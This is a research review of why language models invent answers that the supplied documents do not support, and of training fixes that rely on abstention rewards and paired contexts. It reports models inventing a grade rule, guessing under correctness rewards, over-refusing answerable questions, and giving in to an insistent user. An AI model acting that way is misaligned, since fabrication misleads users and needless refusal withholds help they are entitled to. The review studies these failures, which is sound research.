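| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
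| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

When every training question had an answer in its documents, Llama almost completely stopped abstaining, even though the test prompt told it to say "I don't know" if the context was insufficient. Llama-3.2-3B did the same, while Qwen3-4B over-answered about 74% of the questions in the two parts that resembled its training data.

This experiment is close to a direct test of correctness rewards on document questions, but the reward in the table above scores a wrong answer higher than an abstention, while an ordinary correctness reward scores them equally. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with −1 for both. GRPO uses only relative rewards, rescaled within each group, so on answerable questions this has the same effect as the usual 0 for both. When answerable examples dominated, over-answering again rose and the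 joint score again fell. Correctness rewards can therefore cause over-answering with supplied documents as well as in mathematics, and adding unanswerable examples can prevent much of it.

An even split isn't always enough. In this experiment, Qwen3-4B still over-answered 35.2% of the questions that needed several passages, compared with 15.8% after the paired training.

### Retraining the judges

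If reward models undervalue abstention because their training comparisons include too few good examples of it, better comparisons should fix the problem. Franzone and colleagues tested this by using DPO to train models on preference pairs accompanied by documents. The pairs included some where the documents were sufficient and the preferred response was an answer, and others where the documents were insufficient and the preferred response was to abstain.

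After this training, Ministral-8B preferred the abstention in 78% of the roughly 50 unanswerable test pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, up from 30%. Its preference for answers on answerable questions also rose, from 74% to 93%. The researchers report scores before and after training for five other models, all of which improved on unanswerable questions, by 10 to 40 points, and none of which got worse on answerable ones. When Xu and colleagues changed only the judges' instructions, the weaker judges improved on unanswerable questions but got worse on answerable ones.

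When Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B only to imitate the preferred responses, its overall accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench rose by 3.5 points, compared with 15.9 points under DPO, which also uses the rejected responses. The test favours DPO somewhat, since it measures the gap between the two responses, which DPO directly trains the model to widen. Still, contrasting examples seem to help judges much as paired contexts help models that answer questions.

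Response length was another potential shortcut, because abstentions in the legal data were far shorter than answers. Training on the original pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on legal comparisons only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the researchers lengthened the short responses, training raised it to 81.8%. The test also used lengthened responses, so part of that gain may come from familiarity with their style.

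These results support the view that the preference for answers comes largely from the training comparisons. They don't show that a language model trained against the improved judges would over-answer less, because Franzone and colleagues did not run that experiment.

### Checking the answer after it is written

A reward can also depend on evidence that the model never sees. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A response scored 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between the response and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it scored 1.

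They compared this reward with two others, using the same starting models and the same algorithm. One was a judge model's rating of general quality from 0 to 10. The other, VeriScore, was the share of a response's claims that the pages supported. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Reward | False claims in long responses | Wrong short answers | Open-ended response quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
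| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The general judge is the closest of the three to a user-satisfaction reward. Training on its ratings raised the rate of false claims in long responses by 3.5 points (1.9 points in the smaller Qwen3-4B), but slightly lowered the rate of wrong short answers in both models. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1. Rewarding general quality did little to discourage false claims, but its effect was far smaller than the jump in over-answering in the Marketplace experiment.

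With the binary reward, a model that always abstained would get the maximum reward. The penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. At the optimum of RLHF, the probabilities of correct answers and abstentions rise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change, while wrong answers become much rarer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 30% and abstains 10%. If training removed every wrong answer, the model would answer correctly about 86% of the time and abstain 14%. A model that started at 5% correct, 85% wrong and 10% abstaining would end up abstaining two-thirds of the time.

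The results followed this pattern fairly well. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of questions after training. Wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 27%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was unchanged, so training had not erased the facts from the model.

This reward could teach faithfulness to supplied documents if it required them to support every claim, instead of only checking for contradictions. If the admissions pages say nothing about grades, a check for contradictions would give full marks to an invented 75% minimum. This problem is less serious for Chen and colleagues, who were measuring factuality and retrieved pages likely to settle each question.

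### Feedback after the outcome

Developers who want to keep user feedback can collect it later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues trained a shop chatbot on ratings that users gave after the purchase. It caused users much less regret than the chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction, and they liked it almost as much. This is good evidence that the timing of the original reward was part of the problem.

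If users rate answers after learning the outcome, an invented answer gets a good rating only if it turns out to be right. Suppose students give 1 point to a correct statement about the grade rule, 0 to a wrong one and 0.4 to an admission that the rule is missing. Inventing a rule then has a higher expected score than admitting it is missing only if the assistant expects to be right more than 40% of the time. A university could show raters the actual rule before they score the reply, so it wouldn't have to wait for admissions decisions.

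Like a penalty for wrong answers, feedback of this kind encourages true answers more than faithful ones.

Another option is to reward helpfulness only among honest responses. *HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used DPO in two stages, because training for both goals at once had given unsatisfactory results. The first stage compared honest responses with dishonest ones. The second preferred the more useful of two honest responses, so an invented answer could not be preferred for seeming helpful. The paper's 930 requests were beyond the model's abilities, such as checking tomorrow's travel tickets without access to the airline's database, and did not involve supplied documents. The second stage could still suit an admissions assistant, since it would favour "the rules don't cover this, but the admissions office can tell you" over a bare "I don't know".

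### A small reward for abstaining

Three-way rewards give separate scores to correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave short responses 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should guess whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. On the yes-or-no question of whether a 70% average is enough, a random guess would earn 0.5 points on average, five times the reward for abstaining.

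The small reward nevertheless had a large effect on questions with many possible answers. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Its abstention rate on unanswerable mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 74.2%. The models quickly learned to abstain, but their answers improved more slowly. For MiMo-7B, the other model in the study, most of the fall in wrong answers on TriviaQA came before step 40 of training, when its accuracy had barely risen.

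Whether the model abstained depended on the prompt. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend that developers include the instruction in the system prompt. If someone deleted it, an assistant trained this way could go back to inventing rules.

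### Thinner answers and other abilities

Wang and colleagues also trained the models to write long answers from supplied documents. A response earned 1 point only if the document supported every claim in it, minus small deductions for poor formatting and lack of detail. On FACTS Grounding, a test of long answers based on documents, the share of MiMo-7B's responses in which every claim was supported rose from 35.0% to 79.4%. But the average number of claims per response fell from 14.2 to 5.4, so the number of supported claims fell from about 12 to 5.

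An all-or-nothing reward encourages short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, then

14 claims: 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% chance of full marks

5 claims: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% chance of full marks

The shorter answer gains about 0.29 points on average, more than the largest deduction for lack of detail (0.2). When Wang and colleagues rewarded the number of claims directly, responses became longer but less accurate.

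Chen and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward, but their model lost far less of its useful content. In biographies written by Qwen3-8B, training reduced the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6. The penalty for drifting from the starting model probably helped. Wang and colleagues had removed this penalty, and when Chen and colleagues made it too weak, their model also gave short, uninformative answers.

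Wang and colleagues conclude in their December 2025 paper that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions does not harm its performance on other tasks. Their results support this for MiMo-7B, whose scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by 10 to 17 points. But Qwen3-4B's scores fell in one version of the training, from 62.5% to 55.0% on the 2024 problems and from 50.0% to 43.3% on the 2025 problems. In the other version, its score stayed level on the 2024 problems and fell by 2.5 points on the 2025 problems. The researchers suspect that their training data were worse than the data used to train the original Qwen model, in which case the loss may not come from learning to abstain.

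Other studies also found little harm to general abilities. After the paired training by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better on most tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Qwen3-4B lost about 4 points on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro but gained nearly 2 on a mathematics test. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's average over ten general tests went from 61.6 to 62.2 with the binary reward. However, they stopped training if any score fell by more than 10%, which would have limited the damage.

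### Abstaining when the search fails

Whether abstention training makes a model too cautious depends partly on how over-caution is defined. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B ten retrieved passages and measured what they call over-refusal, which is how often the model declined questions it could answer without the passages. When all ten passages are irrelevant, refusing is correct under the stricter standard of faithfulness, but Joren and colleagues would want the model to answer from its own knowledge.

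R-tuning uses questions without documents and teaches the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. The other training methods add passages to the training examples.

| Training | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant passages | All abstentions, ten irrelevant passages | All abstentions, one passage has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 36.3% | 0.0% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 71.7% | 7.0% |
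| Irrelevant passages; answer only if the fact is known | 27.0% | 42.3% | 23.0% |
| Relevant and irrelevant passages; always answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

R-tuning is the worst method by Zhou and colleagues' measure because it nearly doubles over-refusal, but it is the most faithful method in the table by the measures used in PFaithBench. It abstains on 72% of questions when the passages lack the answer and on only 7% when a passage contains it. The third method reduces over-refusal but makes the model decline 23% of questions whose answer is in a passage. Its training examples taught the model to decide from its own knowledge whether to answer, and the model apparently kept doing so when a passage could have helped.

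None of these methods taught the model to treat the absence of an answer in the documents as a reason to abstain. Developers who want that behaviour have to include it in the training examples, and they need different examples if they want the model to fall back on its own knowledge instead.

### Whether one error has to replace the other

If training changes only how willing a model is to answer, reducing one error will increase the other. Raising the share of answerable examples from 50% to 75% had this effect on Llama-3.1-8B. If training also helps the model distinguish sufficient from insufficient contexts, both errors can fall. On questions that needed several passages, both errors fell in three of the four models after paired training, though Qwen3-1.7B's over-abstaining barely changed:

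| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstaining | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6% → 18.1% | 6.5% → 10.6% | 30.0% → 61.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.4% → 20.0% | 23.9% → 12.5% | 26.0% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.9% → 15.8% | 25.8% → 16.0% | 32.9% → 60.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.0% → 22.8% | 17.9% → 17.8% | 11.4% → 43.7% |

The trade-off is therefore not inevitable for these models, and its size depends heavily on the training data. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B had the most room to improve on both errors because they initially declined about a quarter of the questions they could have answered. Llama-3.1-8B rarely declined such questions at first and became somewhat more cautious after training. Neither error came close to disappearing in any of the four models. On passages that contradict real-world facts, Qwen3-4B's rate of over-abstaining rose from 22.1% to 28.1%.

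Even a small increase in over-abstaining can matter in a product whose search usually works. For Llama-3.1-8B, over-answering fell by 38.5 points and over-abstaining rose by 4.1, so the total of the two errors falls only if the share of questions with insufficient context is above

4.1 / (38.5 + 4.1) ≈ 10%

An admissions assistant whose documents answered 95% of questions would make slightly more of these errors after the training. It would still make fewer mistakes overall, because the training also reduced the rate of wrong answers from 19.7% to 13.0% on questions with sufficient context.

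## Training-objective problem or failure of instruction following

Adding a single instruction can stop a model from inventing answers, which suggests that over-answering is a problem with instructions. Changing the model's training can also stop it, which suggests that the fault is in what developers reward. The distinction affects who should fix the problem. If the admissions assistant invents a 75% minimum because its prompt lacks a sentence, the university can add the sentence, but if the cause is training, the university may have to wait for the model's developer to fix it.

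### The argument from training

The case for blaming the training objective has three premises:

1. At some stage, training scores an unsupported answer at least as high as an honest abstention.
2. Training on those scores makes a model answer more often when the context is insufficient.
3. Finished models over-answer because of that training.

If all three are true, the model is doing what its training taught it to do.

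The first premise holds for ordinary correctness rewards and for many judge and reward models from 2024 and 2025. It doesn't hold for all preference data, since Tülu 3 abstained more after DPO. The second premise has good experimental support, including the Marketplace experiment. The third is the weakest, because most companies don't release the checkpoints needed to test it, and a finished model may have failed to detect the gap.

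The term "objective" also has to cover the training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on answerable examples, it almost stopped abstaining. Their reward penalised unsupported answers throughout, but the data contained no insufficient contexts, so the penalty never applied. A developer could fix this by adding examples with insufficient context. In the Marketplace experiment, the reward itself favoured unsupported claims, so a developer would need to change the reward.

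### The argument from instructions

The rival argument also has three premises:

1. A model fails only if it breaks a requirement that somebody gave it.
2. "Answer only from the reference material" is such a requirement.
3. Supplying documents without a sentence like that is not.

On this view, an unsupported answer is a failure when the prompt states a limit, and no failure when it doesn't.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The third has some support from Mohammadi's pilot, in which two models filled most gaps until they were instructed to stay within the material. But that result shows only what the models did when the prompt stated no limit, not that they were right to do it.

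The first premise is too strong. The invented 75% misleads the student regardless of the prompt, and a university shouldn't have to forbid its assistant from making up rules. The premise is more plausible for the true 65%. If nobody has limited the assistant to the documents, the university may well want it to share what it knows, and Joren and colleagues would accept the answer.

Whether the assistant has failed to follow instructions also depends on whose instructions count. The student is requesting an answer by asking whether 70% is enough, so an assistant that replies "no, you need 75%" does what the student asked but breaks the university's limit.

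### Where surveys of hallucination put it

Another option is to call the behaviour hallucination. Researchers have traditionally divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Both the invented 75% and the remembered 65% would be extrinsic.

For language models, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) replaces this division with one between factuality and faithfulness errors. It splits faithfulness errors into inconsistency with instructions, with context and with the model's own logic. Two later surveys, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), use the same three classes. All three surveys therefore separate breaking an instruction from departing from a document.

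However, the context class doesn't always fit when the answer is missing from the text. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, the class covers a model ignoring or altering important facts in the text, but the admissions pages contain no facts about grades. The definition in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* fits the remembered 65% better because it includes relying on the model's own knowledge, but it also describes the model as disregarding or contradicting the context. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* has a class called "Context Fabrication", which is a better name for an invented figure.

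The closest match is in *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations and a taxonomy with 11 detailed categories. Its category "Baseless Information" covers unsupported content in tasks that "require strict adherence to the given context". This category belongs to the context class, not the instruction class, which covers outputs that perform the wrong kind of task or miss requirements such as format, length, subject or tone.

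Applying that definition can still depend on the instruction, because someone has to decide whether the admissions assistant's task requires strict adherence, and the clearest evidence would be a sentence in the prompt saying so. Adding or removing that sentence could therefore change whether the same reply counts as a context error, even though the taxonomy has a separate category for instruction errors.

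The term "hallucination" fairly describes an unsupported answer but doesn't explain it, because the term applies equally to a model that overlooked a gap in the supplied context, one that learned to guess, and one that disregarded its prompt.

### When the right response is not to comply

Research on abstention approaches the problem from the user's request. In Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI describes the taxonomy behind CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Besides unsafe requests, the taxonomy covers these kinds:

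| Kind of request | Example or description | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: false assumption | When did George Orwell write "Tom Sawyer"? | Correct the assumption |
| Incomplete: underspecified | The user leaves out the country that the question depends on | Ask, or cover several possibilities |
| Unsupported | Events outside the period the model knows about, or output it can't produce | Acknowledge the limitation |
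| Indeterminate | What is the best country? | Say that there is no single answer |
| Humanising | What is it like for you being human? | Depends on the product |

The admissions case doesn't quite match any of these. It resembles an underspecified request, but in such a request the user has left out something they can supply. The student's question is clear, and asking the student for the university's minimum average would be useless. The case does fit AbstentionBench's "underspecified context" scenario, and the broad definition of abstention in the survey *Know Your Limits* would cover a correct reply.

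In CoCoNot, Ai2 counts a direct answer as compliance, so an assistant that invents a figure has complied too readily. Although this sounds like the opposite of failing to follow instructions, both descriptions can be true, because the assistant complied with the student's request but not with the university's limit. "Follows instructions better" is therefore an ambiguous goal for training. A model could become more eager to give users what they ask for, or more careful about limits on what it may tell them.

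### Failing to judge whether the context is sufficient

A fourth classification treats over-answering as a lack of ability. On this view, the model would abstain if it detected that the context was insufficient, but it doesn't.

The evidence from Gu and colleagues only partly supports this view. Their models often mentioned the missing information and answered anyway. An instruction to check first prevented most of these failures, but far fewer of those in which the model never mentioned the gap. Lack of ability therefore explains the failures that remain after the instruction better than it explains the original ones.

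Results for models of different sizes support the same conclusion. On PFaithBench's single-passage questions, Llama-3.1-70B over-answered less than half as often as the 8B version, as one would expect if the larger model read more carefully. On the unfaithful summaries that Zahraei and colleagues studied, the larger model did worse. The gap between reports the model agreed with and reports it disagreed with was 7.2 points for the 8B model and 26.1 for the 70B model.

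Zahraei and colleagues rule out lack of ability as the explanation for the gap they found, because the models faithfully summarised nearly all the reports they agreed with. The researchers also distinguish the gap from hallucination, which they define as fabricating absent content, whereas the models suppressed or changed content that was present. Over-answering and silent alteration both make a model unfaithful, but they probably need different explanations.

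### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Developers' own rules are relevant to whether a model can fail without breaking a stated limit. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its published rules, the Model Spec, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can do no wrong in situations its instructions don't cover.

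According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty value includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model within the developers' constraints. A student therefore couldn't override the university's limit by insisting on an answer.

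An earlier update, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). An unsupported premise differs slightly from a missing answer. It would arise if the student asked, "Since the minimum is 60%, am I safe?" and the documents gave no minimum.

These principles may not settle the harder cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. The invented 75% would be another obvious case, but it is not obvious whether a model should offer a remembered 65%.

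Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows operators, the businesses that build products on Anthropic's Claude models, to restrict what Claude does without giving a reason. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as authoritative advice on delays. A university could limit its assistant to the published rules for a similar reason. Even then, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. An assistant that quietly skipped the grade question would follow the university's restriction but not this default.

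If the operator's prompt doesn't cover a request, Anthropic wants Claude to help by default and to judge what fits the spirit of the prompt. For instance, a customer service assistant for a software product can usually help with a general coding question. This favours answering the student from memory if the university has set no limit. But a university might care much more about an unofficial statement of its entry requirements than a software company would about coding tips.

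Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the constitution, explain that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It includes meeting standards that users expect but might not think to mention. They also ask Claude to admit when it doesn't know something and to avoid expressing more confidence than it has. By that standard, the confident 75% is wrong with or without an instruction. The 65% is acceptable if the model has good reason to be confident, though the assistant should not imply that the figure came from the university's documents.

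Both companies describe intended behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document, even though Anthropic uses it in training.

### Seven replies to the same question

The table applies the four views to the admissions assistant. The "limit" is an instruction to answer only from the documents and to say when they don't cover part of a question. The documents cover the degree and the English test but not grades. The training column gives only a possible cause, because a single reply can't show how a model learned to produce it.

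| Case | Training objective | Instruction following | Hallucination | Judging sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit; invents 75% | Training rewarded guesses | No stated limit broken | Unfaithful and false | May have missed the gap |
| No limit; gives the true 65% from memory | Training rewarded correct answers from any source | No stated limit broken | Unfaithful but factual | May have rightly relied on memory |
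| Limit; invents 75% | Habit of answering outweighed the prompt | Limit broken | Unfaithful and false | May have missed the gap |
| Limit; gives the true 65% from memory | Habit of answering outweighed the prompt | Limit broken | Unfaithful but factual | May have missed the gap |
| Limit; declines all three parts | Training overrewarded caution | Answerable request not met | None | Treated partial coverage as none |
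| Limit; first admits the gap, then says 75% when the student insists | Training rewarded pleasing the user | University's limit broken for the student | Unfaithful and false | Not the problem, since it saw the gap |
| No limit; student asks for a guess; replies "the rules don't say, but I'd guess 65%" | Nothing to explain as a fault | Request followed | Unsupported but disclosed | Recognised the gap |

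The main problem for the instruction-following view is the first case, where a student received an invented entry requirement and yet, on that view, nothing went wrong. A strict hallucination view is weakest when the 65% figure is true, because it implies that a correct and possibly welcome answer is an error even though nobody asked the assistant to stick to its documents.

The case of the insistent student distinguishes giving in to pressure from poor reading. The assistant has already said that the rule is missing, and the student's second message adds no information about it. If the assistant then gives a figure, it can't be because it overlooked the gap. None of the main experiments on supplied documents tested this kind of follow-up, although it is probably where a learned tendency to please would be easiest to see.

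In the last case, strict scoring such as PFaithBench's would mark the guess as over-answering because the assistant gives a figure after a disclaimer. Anthropic's rules would probably allow it, since the student asked for a guess and the assistant labelled it as one.

### Two meanings of "instruction following"

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers use the phrase "instruction following." Wu and colleagues report a trade-off between instruction following and faithfulness. A reader who takes the phrase to mean obeying limits would conclude that models that do this are less faithful, and that over-answering therefore can't be a failure to follow instructions.

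Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because its "instruction following" score covered only open-ended requests, not the prompts with documents. They included a limit on new information in the document prompts so that following instructions would agree with staying faithful to the documents. They expected a model that understood instructions better to also become better at extracting answers from the passages.

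After the chat training, the model wrote better open-ended responses but kept to the limit on new information less often. The result supports both classifications, because the training aimed for the first change and the second is a failure to follow an instruction.

"Instruction following" can also refer to following instructions that a program can check, which Tülu 3's final training stage rewarded. A response could meet a word limit and still contain an invented grade requirement. A high score for "instruction following" may therefore measure something other than whether a model stays within what a document says, so researchers have to test that directly.

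### Where the explanations predict different results

The same reply can be both a training-objective problem and a failure of instruction following, because the first term describes the cause of the error and the second describes the requirement it violated. For example, a model could learn to guess in training and therefore guess even when instructed not to. The two descriptions conflict only if the second is also meant to give the cause, by attributing the error to a missing or disregarded instruction.

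If a missing instruction caused over-answering, adding one should end it. An instruction nearly did so in Mohammadi's pilot, where the gaps in the context were obvious, but models in PFaithBench often over-answered despite such an instruction. This contrast fits the sufficiency view best, because an instruction can't help with a gap the model overlooks.

Prompts also had limited effects on related problems. Ai2 added a system prompt telling models not to comply with the kinds of request in its taxonomy. The prompt helped most with unsafe and humanising requests, had mixed effects on the other kinds, and occasionally increased compliance. Zahraei and colleagues could not remove the unfaithfulness in their summaries by changing the prompt. Asking Llama-3.1-70B to reason before summarising widened the gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

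An instruction that works doesn't rule out training as the cause, because the instruction may be overriding a tendency to answer that the model learned in training. A better test is to keep the prompt fixed and change the training. Zahraei and colleagues gave successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B the same reports and prompts, and the gap widened sharply at DPO. Zhang and colleagues used the same test prompt for every version of Llama-3.1-8B, including the one that almost never abstained. The prompt alone can't explain either result.

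Changes in training can also reduce the problem. Ai2 found that the preference-tuned version of Tülu 2, a predecessor of Tülu 3, complied less overall with requests it should have declined than the instruction-tuned version. This is another reason to attribute the problem to particular rewards and data rather than to preference training in general.

The explanations also suggest repairs that should differ in how long they last. An instruction works only while it is in the prompt, whereas a better-trained model should abstain even without one. There is little evidence that training has this lasting effect. The model trained by Wang, Yang and colleagues stopped abstaining once they removed the instruction from the test prompts, perhaps because it had learned to abstain only when the instruction was present.

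Zhang and colleagues' paired training succeeded, but they tested the models with the instruction still in place, so the result doesn't show whether the problem lies in the training objective or in instruction following. Ai2 found that further fine-tuning improved Tülu 2 7B on both CoCoNot and a separate safety test, largely without harming its general abilities, but neither test was about supplied documents.

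To test this directly, researchers could train a model on paired contexts without telling it to abstain, then give it an ordinary admissions prompt and documents that lack the grade rule. If the model abstained, the university could rely on the training even when its prompt didn't include an instruction to abstain. If the model reverted to inventing a minimum grade, the university would need the instruction as well.
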